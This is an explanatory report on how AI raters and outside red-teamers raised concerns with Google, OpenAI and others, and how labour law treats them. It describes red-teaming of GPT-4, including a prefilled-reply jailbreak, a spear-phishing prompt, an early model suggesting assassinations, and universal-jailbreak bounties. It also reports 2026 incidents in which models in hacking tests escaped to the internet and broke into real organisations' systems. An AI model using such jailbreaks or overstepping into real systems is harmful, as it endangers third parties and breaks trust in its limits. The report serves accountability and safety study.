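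The Alphabet Workers Union filed charges against Appen and Google, as joint employers, on 14 June with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces employees' right to organise. The union's *Workers Behind Google Search & Bard Results Illegally Fired for Speaking Out* (2023) alleges that the workers were illegally dismissed, were ordered not to discuss the dismissals in public, and heard threats that wages might fall if they unionised.

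Nine days later, Appen's human resources department wrote to the six workers to say they would get their jobs back with back pay. Google said the dispute was between the workers and Appen, and that it respected the right of Appen's employees to join a union.

Because the workers were reinstated quickly, none of the published accounts reports a finding on whether Appen broke the law, whether it dismissed them because of the letter, or whether Google was an employer of the six. Reinstating them was not an admission of wrongdoing, but a company confident in its explanation would have had less reason to reverse the decision so quickly.

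The evidence ties the dismissals more closely to organising in general than to the warning about Bard. The Senate record lists Stackhouse alone as the letter's author, but Appen dismissed five others with him. Chang recalls on the labour-law blog OnLabor that raters had demonstrated over pay at Google's headquarters that February, and the union credited its own organising with winning the raters' first pay rise in January. If the six were active in that campaign, Appen had reasons to want them gone before any senator received the letter. On 14 June the union said that the six had lost their jobs after speaking publicly about poor working conditions. Its later victory announcement added that they had also spoken about "the danger of faulty AI products".

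### From the reinstatement to the end of the contract

Stackhouse had no more time per answer after he got his job back. In September 2023, *Statement from Ed Stackhouse* (Stackhouse, 2023) said that raters often had two or three minutes for a task that took ten to verify, and that an automated system could lock them out of paid work if they were slow. Stackhouse said most raters did their best in the time they had, but this left "dangerous gaps that could misinform or mislead users". Incorrect medical advice was one example he gave of what might get through.

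Stackhouse was speaking in Washington on the day of a closed meeting on AI that Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had arranged with technology executives and union leaders. According to CWA, Liz Shuler, president of the union federation AFL-CIO, presented his points about working conditions and reliability at the meeting. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, was due to attend, according to the Office of Rep. Jayapal (2023). Stackhouse's only channel to Google had been a comment box. Getting his argument into the meeting took four months and the AFL-CIO's backing, and for about three weeks he appeared to have lost his job for raising it.

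That day, a group of lawmakers led by Representative Pramila Jayapal and Senator Ed Markey wrote to Google and eight other companies about the conditions of data workers, including those who rate chatbot answers for accuracy and safety. In October, a group of workers and civil-society organisations told Schumer in a letter published by TechEquity Collaborative (2023) that the companies had not adequately answered the lawmakers' questions.

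In January 2024 Google told Appen that it was ending all its contracts with the company from 19 March. Chang puts the value of the business at $83 million. It brought in about a third of Appen's revenue, and Appen said in a company filing that it had no prior knowledge of the decision, as NBC Philadelphia reported. In *Appen Contractors Speak Out Against Contract Cancellation* (2024), the Alphabet Workers Union estimates that the decision affected at least 2,000 workers in the United States and Canada and complains that they would get no severance pay.

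Google said it cancelled Appen's contract as part of a continuing effort to "evaluate and adjust many of our supplier partnerships", according to IBTimes UK's *Google Part Ways With Key Partner In Bard Development*. Nothing published beyond the order of events suggests that Google wanted a vendor whose workers complained less, though workers who had watched Appen dismiss and reinstate six of their colleagues might suspect it. The cancellation came eight months after the letter. Meta, by contrast, openly linked its pause at Sama to the annotators' claims.

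Cutting costs is at least as plausible a motive as retaliation. Allen (2024), in *I’m paid $14 an hour to rate AI-generated Google search results*, wrote in May that Google had brought on other raters that year at $12 and even $10 an hour. Allen was a rater and the union's secretary, so she was a party to the dispute, but her claim supports the cost explanation.

### GlobalLogic's chat rules and the dismissal of Ricardo Levario

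GlobalLogic started hiring "super raters" for Google's AI products in May 2023, the same month as Stackhouse's letter. Most held a master's degree or a doctorate. Ricardo Levario, who had spent almost a decade working in elementary schools, was among the first 25. Super raters graded and rewrote the model's answers for $20 an hour or more, while general raters started at $16. Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic classed Levario as a temporary worker for his whole first year and gave him no paid leave.

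On 21 January 2025 Levario and other union members used GlobalLogic's internal social channels to send all their colleagues a survey about pay and working conditions. Two weeks later the company announced a ban on using those channels during working hours. Levario told Eidelson (2025, *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*) that management also deleted posts about working conditions. In a recording of a staff meeting, a manager encouraged people to keep sharing jokes and memes but said that pay and days off were not appropriate to discuss with everyone.

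The next day Levario filed a whistleblower complaint with Hitachi, the parent company. This bypassed GlobalLogic's managers, but within days GlobalLogic's own head of human resources replied to the complaint, at 8:59 a.m. on a Monday, apparently 10 February. By one o'clock that afternoon Levario had lost his job. He said GlobalLogic told him he had violated the new policy on social channels.

GlobalLogic dismissed two more people in the following weeks. When managers announced heavier workloads, Michael Bailey, another super rater, remarked that it would be nice to still have his laid-off colleagues to help. Managers called him to a disciplinary meeting and told him that his efforts to "rally the troops" were having a bad effect. He recorded the meeting with consent and shared the audio in a private chat for union members. A team leader got into the chat and found the recording, and GlobalLogic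 fired Bailey. The other worker dismissed had warned colleagues that taking on management duties could affect their right to join the union.

The union alleged that Levario's dismissal had a chilling effect on his colleagues. Fraizer reports that union membership tripled afterwards. Both could be true, because joining a union privately takes less courage than posting in a company channel.

None of the three is known to have raised a safety concern. The survey was about pay and conditions, and in April GlobalLogic workers published demands for fairer pay and more job security. But the restrictions on talking also affected the work. According to Fraizer, GlobalLogic's content moderators could no longer ask one another too many questions, even though the company expected them to be 97 per cent accurate. Rachael Sawyer, who worked through a staffing agency, was training Google's AI to filter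 out hateful and violent material. If a moderator on such a project cannot ask a colleague whether a borderline passage counts as a threat, she has to guess or ask a manager. Workers also learn from talking to colleagues whether a strange answer is part of a recurring problem.

GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer. Google said that the raters were "employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet" and that Hitachi was responsible for their working conditions. Google also told Eidelson that it chooses suppliers carefully and audits their compliance with its code of conduct, but it did not publish an audit of GlobalLogic with that statement.

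### Medical answers and layoffs in 2025

Later in 2025, GlobalLogic's raters told the Guardian about having to work fast on difficult subjects, which Stackhouse had also described two years earlier. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* relays one rater's account of being under pressure to work faster while she handled material about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. She imagined somebody sitting in a car just after the diagnosis, "googling what I'm editing".

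Her worry counts as a safety concern as well as a complaint about pace, because she had a specific user and harm in mind. Futurism does not mention whether she raised it with a team lead or anyone else at GlobalLogic before she spoke to the newspaper. Google responded much as it had in 2023, saying that the ratings help it measure how well its systems work and do not directly affect its models.

GlobalLogic laid off hundreds of workers in the first months of 2025. Goreja, summarising a WIRED investigation for India's Business Standard, reported that more than 200 contract workers on Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning in August, the largest number of them at GlobalLogic. Many workers alleged that the layoffs were connected to their efforts to raise concerns about pay, job security and working conditions. Some feared that they had trained the systems that replaced them.

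The claim of retaliation is weaker here than in Levario's case. Levario lost his job within hours of a reply to his complaint, and a new rule had already followed his survey. The August layoffs affected far more people, at a vendor that had been shrinking all year, and falling demand or automation could explain them equally well. GlobalLogic could still have used a general layoff to remove particular critics. Comparing the people it dismissed with those it kept on the same projects would help show whether it did, but nobody has published such a comparison.

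### Which complaints the law covers

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees in the United States when they act together to improve their working conditions, whether or not they have a recognised union. Employees may discuss pay, circulate a survey or complain as a group. The recording of the GlobalLogic meeting matters as evidence because an employer that lets staff chat about films and pets during working hours must generally let them talk about wages too.

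The Act does not cover the self-employed, so most platform workers cannot use it. It also excludes supervisors. The third GlobalLogic worker lost her job for warning that the company planned to have low-level team leaders oversee performance reviews, which might have made them supervisors and so excluded them from the Act.

The Act was written to protect employees, and it benefits a product's users only indirectly. Three decisions show how this affects workers who raise safety concerns. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that employees can keep their protection when they appeal to people outside the company, including legislators, to improve their conditions as employees. That helps someone who writes to a Senate subcommittee about deadlines. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), the Court upheld a television station's dismissal of technicians who handed out leaflets attacking the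 quality of its programmes. The technicians were in a contract dispute with the station, but the leaflets did not mention it. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), the labour board refused to protect nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home, because they were concerned about the residents and not about their own working conditions.

The nurses' case is uncomfortably close to Ana's. If she is an employee of her vendor, and the vendor dismisses her after she speaks up about the chatbot's advice to the man on warfarin, her position under the Act depends heavily on what she said and who joined her.

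| What Ana does | Her likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Reports the dangerous answer to her team lead, alone | Weak. She is acting by herself, for the sake of a user |
| Asks, together with two colleagues, for more time on medical answers because they keep missing dangerous ones | Strong. The request is about their work and comes from a group |
| Writes to a senator with those colleagues and makes the same point about time | Strong, as long as the letter keeps to the connection with their work |
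| Posts online with them that the chatbot is dangerous, without mentioning their jobs | Weak. The company can call it an attack on the product |

Tech workers have an interest in extending these limits. When Google dismissed 28 employees in April 2024 after protests against its cloud contract with Israel, Fortune (2024) expected tech workers to argue that the right to act together should also cover objections to how their tools are used. Whistleblower statutes may protect some reports that the labour act does not.

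The board's staff investigate a charge and, if they find merit in it, prosecute it before an agency judge. Either side can appeal to the board's members in Washington and from there to a federal court. If the charge succeeds, the board can order reinstatement, back pay and a change of policy, but according to Eidelson it cannot impose punitive damages or hold executives personally liable. The six Appen raters, who were quickly reinstated with back pay, therefore got almost as much as they would have from a victory years later.

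Levario's and Bailey's complaints came at a worse time. In late January 2025, President Trump removed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board, which left it without enough members to decide cases. The union filed its charge over Levario's dismissal on 18 February. By late May, two courts had reinstated Wilcox, but the Supreme Court had kept her out of office while the litigation continued. Staff can still investigate charges, but an employer that loses before a judge can appeal to the board, which cannot rule without enough members. None of the coverage reports a decision on either man's complaint.

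### Whether Google was an employer too

A joint employer is a company that shares control over workers with the firm that formally employs them. If the law treats Google as a joint employer, Google must bargain with a vendor's workers once they unionise, and it can be liable for violations of their rights. Google denies that it is the raters' employer. It told Alba that its suppliers determine pay, hours, assigned tasks and any changes of employment.

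Allen disagrees. She logged into Google's portal, followed Google's guidelines and worked to time limits that, she writes, Google assigned. Google also set the ratings she was graded against. Chang, drawing on interviews by TechEquity, describes a similar division across the industry, with the technology company managing tasks and operations and the contractor handling pay and benefits. If the work on Bard was divided this way, Google decided how many minutes raters had for each answer, which was the decision that most worried Stackhouse, while Appen had the power to dismiss him for complaining about it.

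The labour board has accepted this kind of argument in other cases. During the Biden administration, it ruled that Alphabet had enough control over contract staff working on YouTube Music and Google Help to count as their employer. Alphabet refused to negotiate and went to court. Fraizer reports that the board ruled similarly against Google in January 2025, in a case about a different group from the GlobalLogic raters, and that a court nullified the ruling in April. The Appen charges would have required the board to decide the same question for raters, but no ruling followed. The union's 2025 charge over Levario was against GlobalLogic.

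The dispute over who employs the raters gives Google a reason to keep its distance from them, because direct instructions and conversations could serve as evidence that it controls their work. In April 2024 it dropped a rule that vendors must pay at least $15 an hour and provide health benefits, and a spokesperson said the change clarified that Google "is not, and has never been," the employer of its suppliers' staff. Allen adds that Google introduced mandatory training for its own employees on how to deal with contractors. She inferred from screenshots that the training was designed to avoid claims of co-employment, but Google has not confirmed this. If she is right, the same caution would discourage a Google engineer from replying to a rater who had reported a dangerous answer.

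### Safety reports or labour disputes

There is a good case for calling all of this a labour dispute. A union ran both campaigns, whose main demands were about pay, benefits and job security. The charges filed with the labour board concerned the vendors' alleged interference with organising, not the chatbots. A union also gains from talking about dangerous products, because wrong medical advice gets more attention from senators and journalists than a raise of 50 cents an hour.

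However, the wording of the charges is weak evidence of what the workers believed. A lawyer who wanted the six Appen raters back at work had to describe their conduct as organising, because the Act protects organising but gives little protection to people who warn about a product. Raters therefore have a legal incentive to present a safety concern as a complaint about working conditions, and a company can then treat it as only that.

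Stackhouse's letter contained a real safety concern. He described a specific way the rating process could fail, he had a decade of experience with that process, and Google's own instructions show raters judging drug doses. He was predicting a failure, and none of the published accounts of the letter mentions a dangerous answer that had reached the public. The chemotherapy rater's concern was also real, though nobody has reported that GlobalLogic punished her for it. Levario, Bailey and their colleague were in a serious labour dispute, but on the available evidence it was not about the safety of Google's AI.

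Google had the answers, the scores and the time limits, so it could easily have tested Stackhouse's prediction by giving a sample of the same medical answers to a second group of raters, with ten minutes each, and counting the errors the first group had missed. Neither Google nor its vendors have published such a comparison.

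## OpenAI's outside red-teamers and testers, 2022 to 2024

OpenAI has asked outside experts to attack its models before release since 2022, when it launched the image generator DALL-E 2. These testers were better placed than Google's raters to report a problem, because they knew whose model they were testing and could write directly to the developer's staff. Even so, one of them, Nathan Labenz, says OpenAI removed him from its GPT-4 red team in 2022 after he took his safety concerns outside the project. In November 2024, a group of artists testing Sora, OpenAI's video generator, leaked access to it in protest, mainly at how OpenAI had treated them.

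### Labenz's two months with GPT-4

Labenz co-founded Waymark, a small company that makes video advertisements with AI and was one of OpenAI's paying customers. In late August 2022, OpenAI gave Waymark early access to an unnamed model that it later released as GPT-4. Labenz asked to join a safety review, and OpenAI's staff invited him to the red team's Slack channel. He told the full story in November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in an essay titled *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* and on his podcast. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, then broadcast an hour of that podcast along with a new interview.

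According to Labenz's essay, the red team had about 30 members, but only half were active, and most had little skill in getting good results from a language model. OpenAI gave them little direction or feedback. Labenz dropped his other work and tested the model for two months, 80 hours a week.

The early model did whatever the user asked, because OpenAI had trained it to be helpful and had not yet trained it to refuse. When Labenz played an activist who wanted to slow AI down, the model eventually suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named some. Staff told him they would not release this version.

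Labenz became more worried when OpenAI supplied a "safety" version, which it expected to refuse all unsafe requests. The new version refused a blunt question about mass killing, but answered it once Labenz had typed the first few words of a willing reply. Staff could not reproduce the failure he reported, so they asked whether he was really using the new version. He told them he had plenty of screenshots.

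Labenz told OpenAI that he supported the release of GPT-4 because he thought the model was too weak to cause a catastrophe and would do far more good than harm. He was worried about the next model, because what he had seen suggested that OpenAI's models were becoming more powerful much faster than OpenAI was learning to control them.

### From the Slack channel to the board

Labenz asked the staff what conditions the model had to meet before release, and what they would do if a more powerful successor proved uncontrollable. They said there was a plan but they could not discuss it with him. Two weeks after GPT-4's launch, he recalled in *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, an episode of his podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that he had also sent reports to some of OpenAI's wider leadership.

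He then told the staff that they were putting him in an uncomfortable position and that he felt he had to tell someone above them. By his account, they were friendly and did not forbid this, but they did not suggest whom he should contact.

Labenz consulted a few friends who worked on AI safety. They advised him not to go public but to speak to OpenAI's board, which governed the company and included people known for their interest in safety. One of his contacts introduced him to a board member who had seen a demonstration of the model but had never used it. Labenz urged the board member to try it and to find out whether OpenAI's controls were keeping pace.

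Soon afterwards, the staff who ran the red team called Labenz to a video meeting, said they had heard he was talking to people outside OpenAI, and removed him from the red team. Another red-teamer he had consulted had told them. Labenz thinks this person feared that news of such a powerful model would make rival developers move faster, so the informant may have had a safety concern too.

The board member asked the red team's staff about Labenz, who was criticising their work, and formed a view of him from what they said. The board member then wrote to Labenz that he had been guilty of "indiscretions" and that the board member would handle the matter internally.

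OpenAI had reason to object to Labenz's conversations with his friends, because GPT-4 was secret and he had described its abilities to people with no role at the company. The staff gave those conversations, not his opinion of the safety work, as the reason for his removal, so it may have been a penalty for breaking confidence rather than retaliation for raising a concern. But Labenz could reach the board only through his friends. If the staff had given him the name of a board member or a senior safety manager when he said he wanted to go higher, he would have had much less reason to talk to outsiders, and OpenAI would have had a stronger case for removing him if he did.

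### Whether OpenAI paid him

OpenAI did not pay Labenz. He writes in his essay that he heard others were getting $100 an hour, but that nobody at OpenAI mentioned money to him and he never asked. The rate he heard fits *OpenAI’s red team*, in which Murgia (2023) reported for the Financial Times that most of the members she interviewed earned about $100 an hour and that each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the tests. At that rate, two months of 80-hour weeks would have cost OpenAI more than $60,000, although Labenz wondered whether there was a cap.

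The difference probably arose because OpenAI recruited most of the others as experts, while Labenz was a customer who volunteered. He does not mention in his essay whether he signed an NDA, either as a customer or as a red-teamer, so it is hard to judge whether he broke a written promise or only an expectation.

Labenz was a volunteer with no fee to lose, so OpenAI's sanction was to take away his access to the model. He also had a business relationship with OpenAI, whose website featured his company, Waymark, as a customer. In a podcast segment that 80,000 Hours rebroadcast, he said he had not publicly described one of GPT-4's remaining flaws, partly to avoid harming that relationship. A volunteer can therefore depend on the developer almost as much as a paid contractor does.

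### What other sources confirm

Labenz is the only source for the story of his removal. There is no known public reply from OpenAI, its former directors or the red-teamer who reported him, and he has kept the people involved anonymous. He says he has gone over his conversation with the board member so often that his memory of it may not be exact. In the podcast episode of March 2023, he said only that the programme eventually "wound down". He later explained that he had held back the story of his exit because telling it any earlier would have looked like an attack on OpenAI.

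OpenAI thanked him by name in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), along with about 40 other outside testers, and Murgia lists him among the red team members she interviewed. The acknowledgment is consistent with his account, since he had done two months of testing before he was removed.

Helen Toner, who sat on the board until November 2023, has since accused Altman of giving directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. She also said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, according to the South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*. Her remarks are consistent with a director not having tried GPT-4, but they concern the board in general and are not evidence of how OpenAI treated Labenz. Labenz does not claim that his complaint led to Altman's dismissal.

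Other red-teamers had a higher opinion of OpenAI's safety work. Many told Murgia that the company had done a rigorous assessment before the launch. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations and other security testers found that the model's answers became considerably safer during testing. They may have seen versions that Labenz never saw, because the testing ran for six months and he left after two.

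Labenz also changed his mind. A few weeks after his removal, OpenAI launched ChatGPT with a weaker model, and he took this as a sign that the company was testing its safeguards where less could go wrong. He ran his old red-team prompts and found the safeguards much better than before, though still easy to bypass. He also learned that Microsoft's researchers had been studying GPT-4 in depth, and wrote that he would probably have worked much less hard if he had known.

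He was right about the version he tested but had underestimated the work going on elsewhere, partly because of OpenAI's secrecy. He later told the company that keeping red-teamers so badly informed might radicalise some of them. He says the staff replied that they had learned from the first round and would do some things differently.

### The artists who leaked Sora

On 26 November 2024, a group of artists with early access to Sora posted a tool on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The tool let anyone generate short videos through the artists' access. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, describes the artists as volunteer beta testers who accused OpenAI of exploitative practices.

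In an open letter addressed to "corporate AI overlords", the artists said OpenAI had promised they would be "early testers, red teamers and creative partners". They believed it was instead using them for "art washing", using their names to help persuade the world that Sora was good for artists. They said they were not OpenAI's unpaid research department, free bug testers or "PR puppets", according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Generator is Leaked Online by Angry Artists* (2024). TechRadar's *OpenAI’s Sora video generator (briefly) leaked in protest by early users* summarises the grievances as a lack of pay and pressure to talk only about Sora's good points.

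OpenAI rejected the accusations. It said that hundreds of artists had taken part voluntarily, with no obligation to use Sora or give feedback, and that they only had to use it responsibly and not share confidential details. The leaked tool was online for a few hours. The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024) reports that OpenAI then apparently blocked access for all the early testers. If so, many artists who had no part in the leak also lost access, much as Sama's text labellers lost income over a complaint about images.

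The Sora dispute was mainly about pay and publicity. The reported grievances do not include a claim that Sora could injure, deceive or endanger anyone. The leak may have carried more risk than anything the artists complained about, because it gave strangers access to an unreleased video generator.

The complaint about pressure has some bearing on safety. OpenAI said the artists had helped it set priorities for safeguards as well as features, so it was relying on them to notice problems. A tester who expects to lose access for criticizing the company publicly may also soften her private reports. However, the artists alleged pressure over what they said in public, and OpenAI replied that they had no obligation to give it any feedback. Neither side described a tester withholding a fault from OpenAI's staff.

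### The Red Teaming Network's terms

In September 2023, OpenAI announced the Red Teaming Network, a standing group of outside experts. The announcement came almost a year after Labenz was removed and two months before he described his removal. OpenAI might invite members to test a new model or to examine a particular problem in one it had already released.

OpenAI pays members for their time on its projects, so a volunteer in Labenz's position would now be entitled to a fee. Members work under an NDA. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported at the launch that they would also remain anonymous, whereas OpenAI had named the GPT-4 testers in its technical report.

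Members of OpenAI's red-teaming network can still publish their own research, but OpenAI warns applicants that its projects are often under an NDA or stay confidential "for an indefinite period". A chemist in the network can therefore publish her work on drug design but may never be free to describe what she found in OpenAI's model.

OpenAI can publish the finding itself, and it says in its answers to applicants' questions that it has released many of its red-teaming results in blog posts and system cards, which describe a model's risks and tests. This gives the public some information, but OpenAI chooses the results and the wording. A member who thinks a system card understates her finding would probably need OpenAI's consent to say so. Whether a court would enforce an agreement requiring that consent against someone who reported a danger is a separate legal question. Some evaluation organisations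 have since negotiated rights to publish.

The terms do not seem to have silenced red-teamers altogether. Aviv Ovadya, one of the GPT-4 testers, publicly called for more robust testing in the month the model launched (Marketplace, *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says*, 2023). Other testers criticised OpenAI's plug-ins, which connect the chatbot to outside services, in their interviews with Murgia. All of them spoke after GPT-4's release, when its existence was no longer secret, and before the network existed.

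### What red-teamers learn about the use of their findings

OpenAI explained its method in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024), published on 21 November 2024, five days before the Sora leak. In the paper, a red-teaming campaign has four steps: OpenAI chooses testers according to the risks it wants to examine, decides which version of the model they will see, gives them instructions and a way to use the model, and turns their results into data and repeatable tests.

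The instructions may describe the model, its known limits, its existing safeguards, the risks to focus on and how to record results. Testers looking for unfamiliar risks often get open-ended instructions. For each finding, a tester typically records the prompt, the model's answer, the category of harm, a risk level and the reasons for that level.

These instructions would have answered some of Labenz's questions. For example, Ahmad and colleagues explain that an early version without safeguards helps the company understand the basic risks but does not represent the safety of the final product. If OpenAI had told him this in detail in 2022, he might have been less alarmed by the first version. That explanation would not have covered how safe the model had to be before OpenAI released it.

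The paper gives examples of findings that led to changes. DALL-E testers found that they could get sexually explicit pictures by using innocent words for things that look similar, and OpenAI strengthened its defences before launch. According to Murgia, OpenAI also acted on a finding by Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, who had used GPT-4 to design a possible chemical weapon.

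In *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, OpenAI explains that it checks the quality of a campaign's data and can then reuse it in automated tests of later models. A red-teamer can learn from these documents what may happen to findings in general, but to find out what happened to her own, she needs a reply from OpenAI or has to retry the prompt after the release.

One of Labenz's original reports contained a spear phishing prompt, which told GPT-4 to pose as a friendly contact and trick a particular person into revealing private information. The prompt stated openly that this was a crime. Labenz had submitted it in the required format, but it worked on every version of GPT-4 until November 2023. Each time OpenAI updated the model, he tried the prompt again and emailed the result, and staff thanked him for the feedback. GPT-4 Turbo, the new version released that November, refused the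 original prompt but still complied with a subtler one.

He could not tell whether OpenAI had lost the report, found the problem too hard to fix, or decided that the risk was acceptable. He could imagine a decent argument for accepting the risk, since criminals could already use freely available models for the same purpose, but nobody gave him that argument.

### Reporting a finding and contesting a decision

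OpenAI's staff accepted Labenz's reports of faults without complaint for two months, and still accepted his emails about the phishing prompt after removing him. They became guarded when he asked what the company would do about the faults. A red-teamer's job includes finding faults but not objecting to the developer's response, however strong the evidence.

Suppose Ana, the rater from the earlier example, joins the network and finds that a new model recommends ibuprofen to a man on warfarin. She might send OpenAI four messages.

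| Ana's message | What kind of message it is |
|---|---|
| The model gives this dangerous answer, and I rate the risk as high | A finding |
| I tried the new version and it still gives the answer | A finding |
| Why has nobody fixed this, and will you release the model anyway? | A question about a decision |
| You should not release the model until you have fixed it | An objection to a decision |

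OpenAI's form has a place for the first two, but the last two need a person who is willing to discuss the decision. The two groups overlap somewhat, because a tester who rates a risk as high also suggests what OpenAI should do, but a developer can accept her rating and release the model without answering her.

There are good reasons to leave the release decision to the developer. Ana sees one fault and perhaps one version of the model, while the developer can compare hundreds of faults and may have a safeguard outside the model that she has never seen. Testers also disagree with one another, as the security experts on the GPT-4 red team did. If any one of 50 testers could stop a release, the most anxious tester would decide for everyone. OpenAI similarly separated the testers' role from the deployment decision when it thanked the GPT-4 testers and said that taking part was "not an endorsement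 of the deployment plans".

None of this justifies leaving an objection unanswered. Before a release, testers may be the only people outside the company who know about a fault. Ahmad and colleagues value external red-teaming partly because independent experts reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. That benefit is smaller if the experts have no say in which faults the company tolerates. OpenAI could keep the final decision and still name someone outside the project team to receive objections and explain the outcome.

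Labenz wanted stronger protection than that. He proposed that governments stop developers from cutting off red teams for reporting concerns, and hoped that the new testing organisations would write similar protection into their contracts. He also suggested requiring developers of the largest models to allow continuous public red-teaming during training. A rule against cutting people off would have to distinguish a report to a director from a conversation with friends, though one can easily lead to the other, as happened in his case.

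### Bounties in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI has since closed applications to the Red Teaming Network. In August 2025 it invited biology red-teamers to look for a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that defeats a model's safeguards on a set of forbidden questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person whose prompt worked on all ten of its questions, and $10,000 to the first team to succeed on all ten with several prompts. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a prompt that worked on five questions.

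The network pays members for their time whether or not they find anything, while a bounty hunter may work for weeks and earn nothing. OpenAI also sets the bounty's target in advance. A participant cannot win the main prize for noticing some other danger or for arguing that the ten questions are the wrong ones, although OpenAI may grant smaller awards at its discretion.

In both programmes the NDA covers all prompts, the model's answers, findings and communications. There are sensible reasons to keep a working jailbreak for biological weapons secret, at least until OpenAI has fixed it. But "communications", read literally, would also include a participant's email complaining that OpenAI has not fixed it, and any reply.

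## Irregular and the four developers whose models it tested, 2026

In July 2026 the evaluation firm Irregular had to report a fault in its own tests to several competing clients. It had given AI models hacking exercises in an environment that should have been sealed off from the internet but was connected to it. In a small number of runs, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached the internet and broke into the systems of real organisations, mostly mistaking them for part of the exercise. OpenAI's red-teamers, by contrast, had reported faults in a developer's model.

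Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular in 2023 under the name Pattern Labs. It has about 35 employees, and investors valued it at $450 million in 2025, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*, which relays CNBC's reporting. Developers give the firm unreleased models, so its business depends on developers' trust.

### Who found the open connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) credits the discovery to Anthropic's own search, and the dates support this. Other accounts credit Irregular. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 4 August that two outside testing partners, one of them Irregular, had "identified" incidents involving its models. Irregular's 14 August postmortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, describes problems that "we identified" in a review.

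On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from one of its own test environments and broken into Hugging Face, an incident separate from Irregular's tests. In response, Anthropic began searching its records for similar incidents on 23 July, reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. It halted all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents across six runs, and it told Irregular on 27 July.

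Anthropic says neither company knew of the open connection before this review. Irregular does not seem to dispute this, since Globes reports that Irregular named Anthropic as the first to discover the problem.

Anthropic found the fault, and Irregular worked out which other clients it had affected. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July and also told Meta about its case. According to the headline in Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026), Irregular told four AI labs in late July, but one of the four was Anthropic, which had itself informed Irregular.

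Two days is quick for a vendor to tell a client about its own mistake, but it is weaker evidence of what Irregular would have done if it had found the fault alone. Irregular contacted OpenAI on 29 July, the day before Anthropic published, and by then it had little to gain from keeping quiet.

### What each developer knew, and when

Anthropic and OpenAI published most of their own dates. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covers a fourth Anthropic incident, which the company disclosed in September. The little public information about Meta and Google comes from Engadget's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* and Constantin.

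| Developer | When the runs took place | How it found out | When the affected organisations heard | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January, and from April onwards | Its own review on 23 and 24 July; the January case in August | 27 July for two organisations, later for a third; no date for the January case | 30 July; September for the January case |
| OpenAI | No date published | From Irregular on 29 July | By 4 August | 4 August |
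| Meta | No date published | From Irregular, in late July by Irregular's account | No date published | First week of August |
| Google | May | From Irregular, in late July by Irregular's account | No date published | 18 September |

Meta confirmed its case after the news site The Information reported it, and Google confirmed its own to Bloomberg. The public waited seven weeks for the last of the four names, although Irregular says it had told all the relevant developers before the end of July.

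The runs themselves had gone unnoticed for much longer, about seven months in the January case. They were rare, at six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, and Irregular says the models usually strayed late in an exercise, often after hundreds of steps. A random sample of 1,000 of Anthropic's runs would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including one of the six. Trying to load a web page from the test machine would have been a far better check. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called this sort of check "basic control measures" in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

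Anthropic stopped its own tests four days before it told Irregular. In the meantime, Irregular could have kept testing other clients' models in the same environment without knowing about the danger. Nobody has reported that this happened, and Anthropic understandably wanted to be sure of its facts first, in a period that was mostly a weekend. Still, a client that finds an open connection in a vendor's environment should probably tell the vendor before it finishes its own investigation.

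The organisations whose systems the models entered knew even less. The two that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the activity. The total number of organisations is unclear because Irregular says that models from several clients attacked the same real website, whose name matched that of a fictional company in one of its exercises. Adding up the developers' figures would count the website's owner more than once.

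### The refusal to answer and the postmortem

By 7 August Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all come forward. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, asked Irregular whether they were the only clients affected. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and that the firm could not "go into further details" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). The spokesperson said there were "no current open issues", but would not say whether "issues" meant faulty set-ups or undisclosed incidents. If Irregular had told Google in late July, it already knew that those three were not the only clients affected.

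Irregular published its postmortem a week later. At the top, it wrote that it had timed the post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google did not comment publicly for another five weeks. Further down, Irregular wrote, more accurately, that the timing had allowed "some of the relevant parties" to complete their disclosures. The first statement may have been careless rather than deceptive, but anyone who relied on it would have concluded that there were only three clients.

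Irregular also described the incidents as one issue that came from "a single evaluation scenario". This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. The open connection could be their common cause, but Irregular's postmortem focuses on the exercise with the matching company name and explains the others only in general terms.

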